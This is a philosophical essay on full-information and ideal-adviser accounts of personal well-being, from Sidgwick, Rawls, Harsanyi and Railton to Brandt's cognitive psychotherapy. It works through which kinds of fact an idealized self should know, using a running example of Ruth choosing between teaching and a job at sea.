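# What "full information" means for an idealized agent, and which information is relevant to value

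## What does it mean to judge value by a fully informed person's wishes?

On a full-information account, something is good for a person if she would want it, or would want herself to want it, were she fully informed and reasoning well. Good here means well-being, or what makes her own life go better for her, whatever morality may require. Philosophers also call this non-moral good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire the idea. Jeremy Bentham had equated a person's good with pleasure, but Mill replaced pleasure with the preference of a competent judge, someone fully acquainted with both of the options being compared. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, among others, later developed the idea in detail. Their accounts appeal to the wishes of a hypothetical informed self, who is the same person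 with the knowledge she actually lacks.

Most writers in this tradition are subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because of her attitudes, and not the other way round. An objectivist can agree that well-informed people tend to want what is good for them, since he may regard informed desire as a fairly good sign of value. For a subjectivist, as Sobel explains, the desire is what makes the thing good for the person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces the appeal of subjectivism to despair over repeated failures to find an independent notion of goodness, which led major philosophers from Hobbes onward to base the good on desire instead.

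The simplest form of subjectivism holds that whatever a person desires is good for her, even if she lacks ideal knowledge. This view fails because ordinary mistakes can lead people to desire things that are bad for them.

### Means and ends

A woman reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it holds water. This example comes from a post on the forum LessWrong that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote, and it resembles an older one in Bernard Williams's essay "Internal and External Reasons". Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams thought it would be odd to say that this man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he certainly believes that he has one.

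Neither of them wants the liquid for itself. The woman wants the contents of the glass only to quench her thirst. Her desire for them is instrumental, meaning that she wants them as a means, while an intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives a medical case with the same structure. Medicine A is the best treatment for Ron's pneumonia, but he prefers B because he believes B is best. Harsanyi counts A as Ron's informed preference because Ron would prefer it if he knew the medical facts.

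Corrections of this kind are easy to justify, even without a theory of value, because they are judged by what the person already wants. Ron wants to get well and B will not make him well, so telling him this helps him get what he wants.

A longer-term decision is harder to assess. Suppose Ruth has to choose between a teaching post in her home town and a job at sea. She leans towards the sea, partly because she believes the pay will clear her debts within two years. If the pay is too low for that, her mistake is like Ron's. But she also wants to be at sea for its own sake, and teaching doesn't appeal to her. A complete picture of life on board might end her wish to be at sea, or a complete picture of teaching might make her love it for the first time. Her wish to be at sea for its own sake doesn't serve any further aim, so it is not obvious that either change would count as a correction. She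 may have learned something about her good, or the information may simply have changed her, as a long illness might.

This is the contested step, and full-information accounts need it. Two of Sobel's examples show that the theorist has to add desires as well as cancel them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. One could perhaps reply that the man already wants to enjoy his food, and that he would simply learn from the first bite that eating pineapple is a way to do so. That reply is less convincing for Ruth, if she would go on wanting the sea on days when she was cold and bored there. David Enoch, whom Sobel sets out to answer, argues that a subjectivist has no good reason to look beyond a person's actual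 desires.

### Sidgwick to Railton

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first narrows the question to what a man desires for itself and for himself, setting aside what he desires as a means or for other people. He gives the example of a drinker who knows that champagne will disagree with him but still wants it. The drinker foresees the bad effects but has not, in Sidgwick's word, "fore-felt" them, so his desire is as strong as before. Sidgwick therefore identifies the desirable with what a person would desire if he judged it attainable and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. Even this early version of the full-information view therefore requires more than knowing a list of true statements.

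That definition deals with one object at a time, and an object that is just as good as expected may still have terrible consequences. Sidgwick therefore considers defining a person's good on the whole as what he would seek if he foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of seeking it. Sidgwick rejects this too, because some choices change the person who makes them. A man can come to prefer his lesser good to his greater and live till death as a "contented pig", with no regrets. Sidgwick therefore has him compare the consequences of every course open to him now, before any of them has changed him. If Ruth takes the teaching post and ten years later no longer cares about the sea, her contentment does not prove that she chose well. That depends on what she would want today if she accurately imagined both lives.

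Sidgwick granted that this definition was intelligible and that it rested on actual or hypothetical facts, without any separate judgement of value. But he thought it closer to common sense to say that my good is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of his 1971 book, adopted the factual definition without the addition and applied it to whole plans of life. A person's good depends on the plan she would choose after careful reflection, once she had imagined living out each of the plans open to her "in the light of all the relevant facts". She makes no errors of reasoning and has no misconceptions about what she really wants. Rawls also describes this plan as the one a person would adopt "if he possessed full information", and he calls it objectively rational. A plan is subjectively rational if the person has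 done the best she can with the information available to her, and then nobody can fault her for it, even if it turns out badly.

Rawls also discusses how ends can be criticized. Some depend on false beliefs. A mathematician who sets out to prove that pi is an algebraic number will give up that aim once he learns that it is not one. Other desires have a doubtful history, such as an aversion that began with an accidental association in childhood, or a want made urgent by an earlier period of deprivation. Knowing where a desire came from can weaken it. But Rawls does not reject every desire with a doubtful origin, since it may still fit into a rational plan and even improve it. If Ruth's dislike of classrooms began with one cruel teacher, she has reason to reexamine it, though she may still find it reasonable. Her decision is further complicated because, as Rawls notes, anyone choosing an occupation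 is also partly choosing what they will later want.

According to Loeb (1995), Brandt counted a desire as rational only if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. In 1982 Harsanyi, as quoted by crazy88, defined a person's rational wants as those that fit the preferences he would form if he knew "all the relevant factual information", reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the frame of mind that best favours a rational decision. In his later paper Harsanyi shortened this to "informed preferences", those a person would have if he had all relevant information and made full use of it.

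Harsanyi builds little into the standard, as his discussion of painkillers shows. He supposes that most patients with a very painful disease would choose to go on taking strong drugs. Freud refused them in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Harsanyi accepts the patient's own considered judgement in either case. What is good for two people can differ, even if they have the same facts and reason equally well, because they care about different things.

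Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes the idealization most explicitly. He starts with an actual individual, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and "full factual and nomological information" (nomological means concerning laws of nature) about his physical and psychological constitution, capacities, circumstances, history "and so on". This idealized A, called A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. On this account, what is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want.

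Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how quickly clear liquids would help and how distasteful Lonnie would find them, and he would want Lonnie to want them. A second traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids, drinks them, and feels better. Railton takes the contrast to show that a person's interests can explain how his life goes whether or not he knows what they are.

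Railton adds the qualification that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body, tastes and situation. The hypothetical wishes of Lonnie-Plus reveal those facts rather than create them, much as a perfectly informed physicist's estimate of a decay rate reveals the physics of the sample. This is in slight tension with Sobel's definition of subjectivism, on which desires ground value. The two are easier to reconcile if the relevant facts about Lonnie include his own dispositions to want things, as they do in Railton's account.

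Lonnie's case, though, is weak evidence for the contested step. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, points out that clear liquids are only a means for Lonnie and that the intrinsic good is his health. He is in the same position as the woman with the bleach. Zhuang offers a harder case: David, miserable abroad, wants to turn on the radio and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If the festival is good for him because he already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind more than Railton wants. If it is good for him only because an informed David would become a music lover, it is unclear what that has to do with the actual David, who feels nothing for music. Railton can begin to answer this, because he counts a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts about the actual person.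 If David could come to love music, that is already a fact about him, but whether it makes the festival good for him today is still open to dispute.

### "Full" and "relevant"

The four writers require different information. Sidgwick requires accurate foresight of the consequences of every available course of action, and uses neither "full" nor "relevant" in the passages that matter here. Harsanyi writes "relevant" in both versions of his account. Railton writes "full" but lists only facts about the person and his circumstances. Rawls uses both words on one page as if they were interchangeable. Shemmer similarly moves from "the relevant information" to "full information" within a few lines when he introduces these theories.

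The two wordings are interchangeable only if learning irrelevant facts would not change anyone's wishes, which is not obvious. If a fact with no bearing on Ruth's choice could still put her off the sea, her good under Railton's wording might differ from her good under Harsanyi's. A theorist who writes "relevant" needs a test of relevance, and avoiding that test by writing "full" means having to imagine a mind that takes everything in.

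### From informed wishes to informed advice

The early formulas have another fault, however much the informed self knows. They make a person's good depend on what she would want if she were informed, but an informed person has different needs. crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but her informed self has no desire to do so because she already knows them. The formulas likewise imply that Ruth would gain nothing from asking the shipping company how long the voyages last, which is absurd because she doesn't know.

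The mismatch also affects tastes and abilities. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self would like to tackle a hard problem, but we can infer very little from this about what a good life for the labourer would be.

Railton therefore revised the older formula, on which something is good for a person if her informed self would want it. On his version, her informed self would want her, in her actual condition and circumstances, to want it. In a note to *Moral Realism*, he gives the film-goer's problem in general form. A's fully informed self, A+, wants no more information because there is none left to get, but he might well want to want more if he were in A's place. The informed self is now an ideal adviser who forms wishes on behalf of the actual, uninformed person. According to crazy88, the name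 "Ideal Advisor theories" comes from the philosopher Connie Rosati.

This change creates a new difficulty, because a wish about what someone else should want need not be a wish for her good. Shemmer gives the example of John, who would like his neighbour to clean their common path more often, a wish that serves John. Similarly, if an informed self wanted leisure for herself and drudgery for her actual self, her wishes would not show what is good for her actual self. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards a person means aiming at her well-being, which is what Railton set out to explain.

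Railton's wording offers some protection, because A+ is to consider what he would want *if he found himself in A's place*. A+ is then planning for a life he imagines as his own, so ordinary self-concern can largely, though perhaps not fully, take the place of benevolence. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires while he imagines this. He treats this as a measurement problem, in which the procedure may disturb the interests it is supposed to detect. Critics go further and doubt whether the wishes of someone so changed have any authority over the person she used to be.

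The ideal adviser differs from the ideal observer, which crazy88 associates with Roderick Firth's 1952 work. An ideal observer is an impartial, all-knowing judge who is not a version of any particular person and whose reactions are said to determine what is morally right. Sidgwick draws a similar distinction between what a person would desire if only their own existence were in question and what they would desire if they were equally concerned for all existence. In Ruth's case, an ideal observer would weigh the pupils' need for a teacher and the crew's need for another member. Ruth's ideal adviser would consider the pupils and crew only insofar as they make Ruth's own life go better or worse.

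An adviser's verdict can therefore be morally objectionable, and Railton accepts this. He thinks some people may be made in such a way that they need rather unappealing things to flourish. He would rather call a cruel desire morally bad than insist that satisfying it could never be good for the person who has it.

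## Which kinds of fact would "full information" include?

A theorist who asks what Ruth would want if she were fully informed has to decide what knowledge to give her. Every version of the account includes at least some particular facts about her options, such as the pay at sea and the length of the voyages.

### Laws, consequences and logic

Particular facts are of little use without the laws of nature that connect them. Suppose the crew repaint the hold at sea every month and Ruth has weak lungs. Her informed self could know both facts and the exact composition of the paint, but still send her aboard because she didn't know that the solvent inflames lungs like Ruth's. This is why Railton asks for "nomological" information. Lonnie-Plus could have had a complete description of the milk and of Lonnie's body without knowing that milk makes dehydration worse.

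Facts and laws together yield consequences, and Sidgwick wanted the person to foresee the consequences of every course open to her. The courses she doesn't take matter as much as the one she does. If Ruth goes to sea, the facts about her next ten years will include many about life on board but none about her career as a teacher, because she won't have one. Her informed self therefore also needs to know how teaching *would have* gone. Without that knowledge she can't compare the two lives, just as one of Mill's judges can't compare two pleasures after trying only one.

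Someone can also know all the premises and miss the conclusion. Ruth may know that she owes 30,000 pounds and that the job at sea would leave her 1,000 pounds a month to pay it off, yet still believe that two years will clear the debt. She would be 6,000 pounds short even without interest. Brandt includes logic on his list, along with scientific evidence. Rawls, Harsanyi and Railton get much the same result by requiring good reasoning instead of extra knowledge. Rawls's mathematician needed only to see that the axioms he worked from already ruled out his project. But nobody could go through *all* the logical consequences of what she knows, because there are infinitely many, so this item alone raises the question of how capable a mind the account needs.

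### Facts about the person

Many of the facts on Railton's list concern the person herself. Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, explains why she might not know them. He writes about reasons for action, not well-being, but he too starts from what the agent already cares about, which he calls her subjective motivational set. The set includes her desires in the narrow sense, as well as her loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things. She may not know everything in it. Ruth may be far more attached to her home town than she realizes, and an informed self who didn't know this would recommend the sea, where Ruth would be homesick within a month.

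Williams adds that a desire the agent is unaware of gives her a reason to do something only if the action is rationally related to it, meaning that she could arrive at the action by deliberating from that desire. An unconscious desire may not meet this condition. If Ruth is drawn to the sea because, without knowing it, she wants to wash away a childhood disgrace, the voyage may symbolize that wish but do nothing to satisfy it. The wish would then help explain why she sails without giving her a reason to sail.

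The facts about Ruth also include what she doesn't know. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, asks whether what a person ought to do depends on all the facts or only on her evidence. In a note, he considers leaving facts about the agent's beliefs and knowledge out of "all the facts". He finds the result extremely implausible, because it would seem that nobody ever ought to learn anything. Similarly, an ideal adviser can want Ruth to ring the shipping company only if the adviser knows that Ruth doesn't know something the company could tell her.

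Full information might also include what the person is going to do, and knowing this may interfere with her deliberation. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that a being who knew everything could not rationally deliberate at all. He accepts that someone can know she will mow the lawn because she has decided to. But if she knows it in some other way, for example from a complete knowledge of her brain and the laws that govern it, there is no point in asking herself whether to mow. Ordinary self-prediction doesn't have this effect. A writer who knows that he never finishes a paper without a deadline can still think about whether to finish this one, because this time he might surprise himself. Baker therefore limits his claim to people who are certain what they will do. An omniscient being would be certain, since she would know that she was omniscient and that any evidence against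 her beliefs was misleading.

Baker aims this argument at theories that explain *all* practical reasons by the choices of an ideal agent, and he leaves open whether it affects accounts of a person's good such as Railton's. I suspect Railton's account can avoid at least part of it.

His adviser forms wishes about what the actual person should want, and someone can wish that Ruth would stay ashore even while certain that she will sail. The difficulty may return if the adviser must form those wishes by treating the choice as her own, as A+ does when he imagines himself in A's place.

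### Acquaintance

A long list of true statements might still leave out what it is like to be at sea. Sidgwick's champagne drinker had this kind of gap in his foresight, and Williams allows for such gaps too. On his view, someone may think he has reason to bring about a change only because he hasn't imagined living with it fully enough. He may lose the desire once he has a more concrete sense of the change, and imagination can also give him new desires. Michael Smith, in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, points out that Williams's official account therefore gives separate roles to knowledge and imagination.

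Sobel makes acquaintance central to the case for idealizing. He thinks we should trust informed desires because they respond to an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. The man who has never tasted pineapple would learn little about its taste from chemical facts. Acquaintance is also the most demanding requirement so far, since the informed self must be acquainted with every life she compares, and critics doubt that one mind could be acquainted with them all.

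### Five specifications

Writers on ideal agents and observers combine these ingredients differently, and their verdicts could differ in a fuller version of Ruth's case. The pay is too low to clear her debts in two years. Published records she has never seen show that many sailors on this line damage their hearing. The solvent in the paint will ruin her lungs, but no one will discover the connection for another thirty years. She would also find the night watches tedious.

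Williams requires the least information. On his view, a desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if she is wrong in thinking that the act would help to satisfy it. This excludes any desire that depends on Ruth's mistake about the pay, but not her wish to be at sea for its own sake. Williams also counts some facts about which a person has no belief, provided their relevance to her actions is "fairly close and immediate". If it isn't, we should say only that she *would* have a reason if she knew. He doesn't draw the line exactly, though he connects it with whether her ignorance helps to explain what she actually does. The hearing records are probably relevant enough to count, but the solvent is a harder case. On Williams's view, Ruth still has a reason to go to sea if neither the records nor a more vivid idea of the night watches ends her desire.

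Brandt counts logic and available information, which is roughly what the science and public evidence of the person's own day support. The hearing records count no matter how close they are, but the solvent doesn't, because no one in Ruth's day has evidence about it. If Ruth cares more about the sea than about her hearing, she would therefore still choose the sea, and her choice would be fully rational by Brandt's standard even though it will ruin her lungs.

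*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which for Lewis means full imaginative acquaintance with the thing rather than belief in every true proposition about it. Sobel connects this with our everyday habit of trying to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it would be good for us, and trusting our desires more afterwards. Ruth would have to imagine the night watches accurately, including their tedium. She would also have to imagine the lung disease if she is valuing this particular voyage, but not if she is valuing life at sea in general, which need not include it. Even then, she would have to imagine only the breathlessness and would not need to learn any chemistry. Lewis's standard is less demanding than Brandt's in that respect, but more demanding in another,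 since a person could master the public evidence and still have a dull imagination.

Smith at first required the ideal agent to know all the relevant facts. According to Baker, he later described the agent as omniscient and "possessed of all true beliefs". The requirement is this strong because even a perfectly rational agent will choose badly if she is ignorant of something that matters. Under the stronger standard, the solvent counts even if no scientist could know about it, and if Ruth cares more about breathing than about the sea, the verdict changes to teaching.

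Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can picture them vividly. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) distinguishes this observer from a more modest one who is fully informed only about the case he is judging. Firth was explaining moral rightness, so only his standard of knowledge carries over to Ruth's good. Unlike Smith's earlier standard, it includes facts that have nothing to do with her choice. Kawall considers the worry that an omniscient observer's view of a white lie might vary with the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He replies that this is possible, but that we have no reason to take it seriously until someone explains why the observer would react that way.

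That is a fair reply for Firth's observer, who is also dispassionate, but Ruth's informed self keeps Ruth's temperament. If she knew the details of every drowning in history, she might lose all desire for the sea even if her own ship were perfectly safe. Smith's earlier standard could then favour the sea and Firth's the classroom, even though nothing about what would actually happen to her had changed.

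### Leaving out evaluative facts

Firth's restriction to non-ethical facts is meant to keep the informed self's wishes from merely reporting what is already good. If the informed self knew that teaching would be better for Ruth, and wanted what is better for Ruth, she would want Ruth to teach, but her wish would only report that fact. Kawall makes the corresponding point about an ideal observer, whose approval is supposed to make actions right and not just detect that they are.

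Enoch's objection to idealization depends on the same distinction. As Sobel reports it, we have good reason to charge a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, we would have no such reason to improve the watch. Enoch concludes that theorists who improve a person's desires are treating those desires as instruments for detecting an independent value. Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These steps give her a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like, and the tester can take them without knowing which flavour should win. The reply works only if nobody tells the taster which flavour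 is best for her, which is what giving her evaluative information would do.

The theorist needs to withhold only the evaluative facts that the account is supposed to explain and any that depend on them. Firth has to withhold facts about right and wrong. A theorist explaining Ruth's good has to withhold facts about what is good for her, but could let her informed self know that breaking a contract is wrong, unless its wrongness depends on what is good for people.

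Withholding a fact achieves little if the informed self can work it out. Smith (1989), in a paper for the same symposium as Lewis's, discusses a principle of limited altruism: if a person can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is to that extent desirable. If the principle is valid, anyone who accepts the facts about the circumstances but not the conclusion about value violates a norm of reason. A perfect reasoner with all the non-evaluative facts could then derive the evaluative ones. Smith grants that there may be no valid principles of this kind, and he holds that judgements of moral rightness would then be, strictly speaking, false unless we revised our idea of rightness. A subjectivist about well-being has to keep any similar principle about a person's good out of her definition of "reasoning well". She can require consistency and an efficient choice of means, but if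 good reasoning includes recognizing what is worth wanting, the informed self's wishes once again only reflect what is worth wanting and do not determine it.

### "Cruel" and "humiliating"

Some descriptions are hard to sort into fact and evaluation. Suppose the first mate on Ruth's ship humiliates new sailors or treats them cruelly. Philosophers call words like "humiliating" and "cruel" thick terms because they describe what happens and evaluate it at the same time. An informed self who learns that the voyage will be humiliating learns something about it, but she also comes close to being told whether it will be good for Ruth. Without that information, she would be missing one of the most important facts about the job.

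The obvious remedy is to tell her everything that happens without using the word "humiliating": what the mate says, who is listening, how Ruth's face burns, and that she eats alone for weeks afterwards. On one view of thick terms, this leaves out no facts, because "humiliating" combines a description of such events with a condemnation of them, and the theorist meant to withhold the condemnation. Opponents reply that no neutral description picks out the right cases. A joke between friends may use the same words as the mate's remark without being humiliating, and on their view only someone who understands why people condemn humiliation can tell which new incidents count as humiliating.

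Even if the opponents are right about the meaning of the word, this is only a limited problem for the more demanding specifications, since an informed self who knows every incident on the voyage, and how everyone present took it, has no new incidents to classify. It is a bigger problem for Brandt's version, because public evidence about a shipping line comes in general terms, and the most accurate report available might be only that its officers humiliate trainees.

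Acquaintance raises a further problem. To feel humiliated is partly to judge that one has lost standing, so an informed self who imagines the feeling accurately must imagine making an evaluation. But the informed self can know the psychological fact that Ruth would make that judgement without knowing whether she would be right.

"Cruel" is more difficult. Whether the mate is cruel or merely strict may depend on whether the pain he causes is out of proportion to its purpose, and we can't determine that from a record of anyone's feelings. The theorist could let the informed self know that he is cruel, since this is mainly a judgement on him, and a voyage under a cruel officer might still be good for Ruth overall. The theorist would then withhold only descriptions that already imply something about how well Ruth's own life goes. But if some truths about Ruth's life can't be put in neutral terms,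 even this narrower exclusion leaves her informed self without all the facts about it.

### Outcomes and probabilities

Another question is what the informed self knows about the future. Kiesewetter discusses a case from Frank Jackson in which a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. A fully informed doctor would give the cure. Jill therefore knows that her informed self would not choose A, yet A is the only responsible choice.

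Kiesewetter thinks this refutes the view that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts. Defenders of that view reply that Jill ought to give the cure but would deserve blame for trying. He answers that this doesn't explain what could guide her to the drug that everyone agrees she should give. Counting only facts that some human being could know, as Judith Jarvis Thomson has proposed, doesn't help either, because Jill may know that someone has identified the cure but be unable to find out what it is. Limiting the facts to Brandt's available information could leave her in the same position if the answer were in a journal she couldn't get.

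The objection is less damaging to an account of a person's good. The curing drug would be best for the patient even if nobody could identify it. Under Rawls's distinction between objectively and subjectively rational plans, Jill can choose reasonably and still not choose what is best.

In Jill's case there is already a fact about which drug cures. When an outcome depends on real chance, there may be no fact yet about what it will be. If the laws of nature leave the outcome open, someone who knew those laws and everything that has happened so far would know only its probability. Railton lists laws, circumstances and history, which suggests that his informed self would know only the odds. Sidgwick's "perfect forecast" suggests that she would know the outcome, and so does Firth's omniscience if it extends to the future.

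The two readings can lead to different recommendations. Suppose Ruth can bet 1,000 pounds that a radioactive atom will decay within the hour, and the chance of this is exactly one half. If the atom decays, she receives 1,800 pounds, and if it doesn't, she receives nothing. Assume that she cares only about the money and values each pound equally. Her expected return is 900 pounds, which is 100 less than her stake, so an informed self who knows only the probability would want her to refuse. But if the atom will in fact decay, an informed self who knows this would want her to bet, because she would gain 800 pounds.

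Baker gives a reason to prefer knowledge of outcomes. Even a slight doubt can keep a rational agent from a venture that would have succeeded, so an ideal agent with any doubts would sometimes miss a goal she could have reached. This is persuasive if we are asking how well Ruth's life will go, since winning the bet would leave her better off, but less so if we are asking whether the bet was worth taking when it was offered. Full-information accounts are meant to identify both what is good for a person and what she should aim at, and in Ruth's case these differ.

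Knowledge of outcomes raises a further difficulty for options the person doesn't take. The atom will decay whether or not Ruth bets on it. But if the bet depended on a random device that ran only after she paid, and she kept her money, there might be no fact about how the device would have come out. The same could be true of her career. Suppose Ruth sails and breaks her leg in a storm that could easily have missed the ship. An adviser who knows the whole actual future will compare the broken leg with only the odds of how teaching would have gone. If Ruth teaches instead, the adviser will know how the teaching went but have only odds for sailing. The adviser's recommendation could then depend on which job Ruth actually takes. A theorist can avoid this by giving the adviser only probabilities for both jobs, but then the adviser will sometimes recommend refusing a bet that would have won. The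 theorist could instead hold that there is always a fact about how an untaken chance would have turned out, but this is hard to defend if the laws of nature leave it open.

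## Is information relevant whenever it would change what a person wants?

Rawls and Harsanyi write as if everyone knew which facts are relevant to a person's good, but Richard Brandt gave a rule for identifying them. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he held, roughly, that a piece of information is relevant to a desire if having it in mind would change that desire. This criterion of relevance is causal because it depends only on the effect the information would have on the person, not on whether it *ought* to have that effect.

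The rule has obvious appeal. Ruth's informed self does not need to know the colour of the ship's funnel if learning it would not change her wish to be at sea. But if the hearing records would weaken that wish, then without them she is missing something that matters to her.

### Cognitive psychotherapy

Velleman (1988) reports in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt applies the rule only to available information, meaning the science, public evidence and logic of the person's own day.

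The person then goes through what Brandt calls cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, she confronts her desires with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it", in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. The procedure involves no therapist, and Sennett warns against confusing it with the school of treatment of the same name. Brandt rules out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. So Ruth would repeatedly picture the night watches when she is thinking about going to sea, but an aunt she admires could not tell her that life at sea is splendid, and nobody could pay her to prefer it.

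A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it, and irrational if it could not survive. So a desire to teach could be rational for Ruth even though she doesn't have it today, if the treatment would produce it.

Brandt is mainly concerned with intrinsic desires. Sennett guesses that this is because they should be the hardest to change, and because most people already accept that facts can change a desire for something as a means. If the procedure works on intrinsic desires, it can correct ends as well as means, which is the contested claim.

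It isn't obvious why facts should affect an intrinsic desire. Brandt's answer comes from the psychology of learning, as the philosopher Adrian Piper explains in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. We come to like a neutral thing by meeting it together with something we already enjoy, and to dislike a pleasant thing if the thought of it repeatedly comes with something unpleasant. A liking for one thing also spreads to others that resemble it. Piper gives the example of a baby who associates condensed milk with being cared for and grows into an adult who craves the milk and neglects her friends. If she repeatedly reminds herself that the milk and the care are different things, the craving should weaken. Someone whose parents punished him for playing might lose his aversion to fun in the same way.

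If Ruth's dislike of classrooms began with one cruel teacher, it is a desire of this kind (Brandt treats aversions the same way as desires). Rawls would have her look at its origin and then decide whether she still finds the dislike reasonable. Brandt would have her repeatedly picture the differences between that teacher's classroom and the one she would work in, and see whether the dislike goes away. He would give no separate weight to her own opinion of the dislike.

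### Keeping values out

Brandt wanted the test to contain no value judgements because he meant it to replace them. As Sennett explains, he proposed that "rationally desired" could replace "good" without losing any identifiable point people make with that word, and would also let them raise questions about desires for which "good" is too inflexible. A test that required Ruth to keep the desires worth keeping would be useless for this purpose. Brandt made the exclusions for the same reason, since praise from an admired aunt could pass the aunt's values on to Ruth as if they were information.

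Piper adds a reason from the debate over Rawls. Rawls derived principles of justice from an imaginary choice by people who don't know their own place in society. Critics complained that his description of these people already favoured liberal democracy. Brandt hoped to avoid this complaint by admitting only facts and logic.

Brandt doesn't escape it completely. Piper points out that his procedure gives cognition priority over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny priority over spontaneity. She doesn't object to this, because she thinks rational discussion is impossible without some such priorities. Sennett does object. He argues that repetition, vividness and good timing, like the influences Brandt excludes, are not facts or logic, and that a person can fully believe her train leaves at nine without rehearsing it. He grants that they may be less objectionable than those influences, since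 they don't seem to depend on anyone's prior values. One can repeat every fact equally often, whereas the aunt's praise favours one side. Velleman's further objection to the demand for vividness concerns how facts are presented.

Sennett's other complaint is that Brandt relied on evidence from real therapies but removed the relaxation, without showing that the facts would still work. Many of these therapies combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, perhaps because people take in information better when they are calm. Suppose the facts would overcome Ruth's dread of classrooms only if she was relaxed. Then they are irrelevant under Brandt's rules but would become relevant if he allowed breathing exercises, even though the information about classrooms is the same in both cases.

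### The unmoved drinker

The best-known problem with the causal criterion is that some people's desires do not respond to facts. Piper imagines wanting "alcoholic oblivion" and reading in *The New England Journal of Medicine* what alcohol does to the liver and how it shortens life, without the desire changing. By the causal criterion, the medical facts are then irrelevant to whether the desire is rational, however pertinent they look to everyone else, so nobody can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant information. If no information affects the desire, it counts as rational whatever it is a desire for.

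Sennett quotes Brandt as accepting that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that by Brandt's definition "these qualify as rational". Sennett replies with two examples that he regards as paradigm cases of irrational behaviour, a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. He also warns that claiming such people can't really have appreciated the facts is speculative or begs the question without independent evidence.

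Piper's example is weaker than it looks, since reading an article isn't cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt asks what would happen if the drinker pictured liver failure vividly and repeatedly, at the times when he wanted a drink. Piper argues similarly about decisions already taken. Brandt admits that a finite mind can't represent every feature of its options adequately, or even equally, at once. Piper concludes that, without a further criterion of adequate representation, we are free to say that whatever failed to influence a decision was irrelevant to it at the time. But the causal criterion concerns what *would* have influenced it. If Ruth glanced at the hearing records and signed on anyway, but would have refused had she pictured being deaf at forty, the records were relevant when she ignored them. Piper is right, though, that Brandt needs to say when a person has pictured something well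 enough. If the drinker is still unmoved after fifty attempts, Brandt can't use that as evidence that he hasn't yet pictured liver failure well enough.

Relevance also depends on the desire in question. The medical facts might leave the craving at full strength but strengthen the drinker's wish to stop, because he wants to see his daughter grow up. They would then be relevant to that wish, and perhaps to what he does. The awkward verdict applies only to the craving, which Brandt must still call rational. Railton's version does better here because it is based on what the informed drinker would want himself to want, and he might well want to be rid of a craving that no fact can weaken.

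Another drinker might have no such wish, and might not care about his liver or his lost years however vividly he pictured them. In his case, Piper's complaint applies to subjectivism in general. Harsanyi accepted both the patient's preference for the drugs and Freud's preference for the pain, and it is hard to see how he could reject this drinker's preference without saying that some things are bad for a person who has no informed objection to them.

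Sennett suggests sorting desires into three groups. A desire is irrational if facts would destroy or change it, rational if facts would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if facts would leave it alone. The drinker's craving then counts as non-rational instead of rational. But plenty of innocent tastes are just as immune to information. If someone loves the smell of rain and no fact would change this, her love of it is non-rational too. A theorist who identifies the good with what is rationally desired must then deny that smelling rain is good for her, or find another way to distinguish her love of it from the drinker's craving.

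Norman Daniels, whom Sennett cites, would prefer to use stronger techniques on clearly mistaken desires. But we would first need to know which desires are mistaken, which we were supposed to learn from the test.

### A circle or a weak test?

Piper also charges Brandt with circularity. On her reading, he suggests that information is relevant if it causally affects desires, and that it will causally affect desires if it is relevant. But any definition yields two such conditionals. For example, a closed figure with three straight sides is a triangle, and a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides. Brandt's definition would be circular only if we had to know whether a fact was relevant before we could find out whether it affected desires. We don't have to know this, because someone could discover that a photograph of a diseased liver weakens the drinker's craving without having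 any view about relevance.

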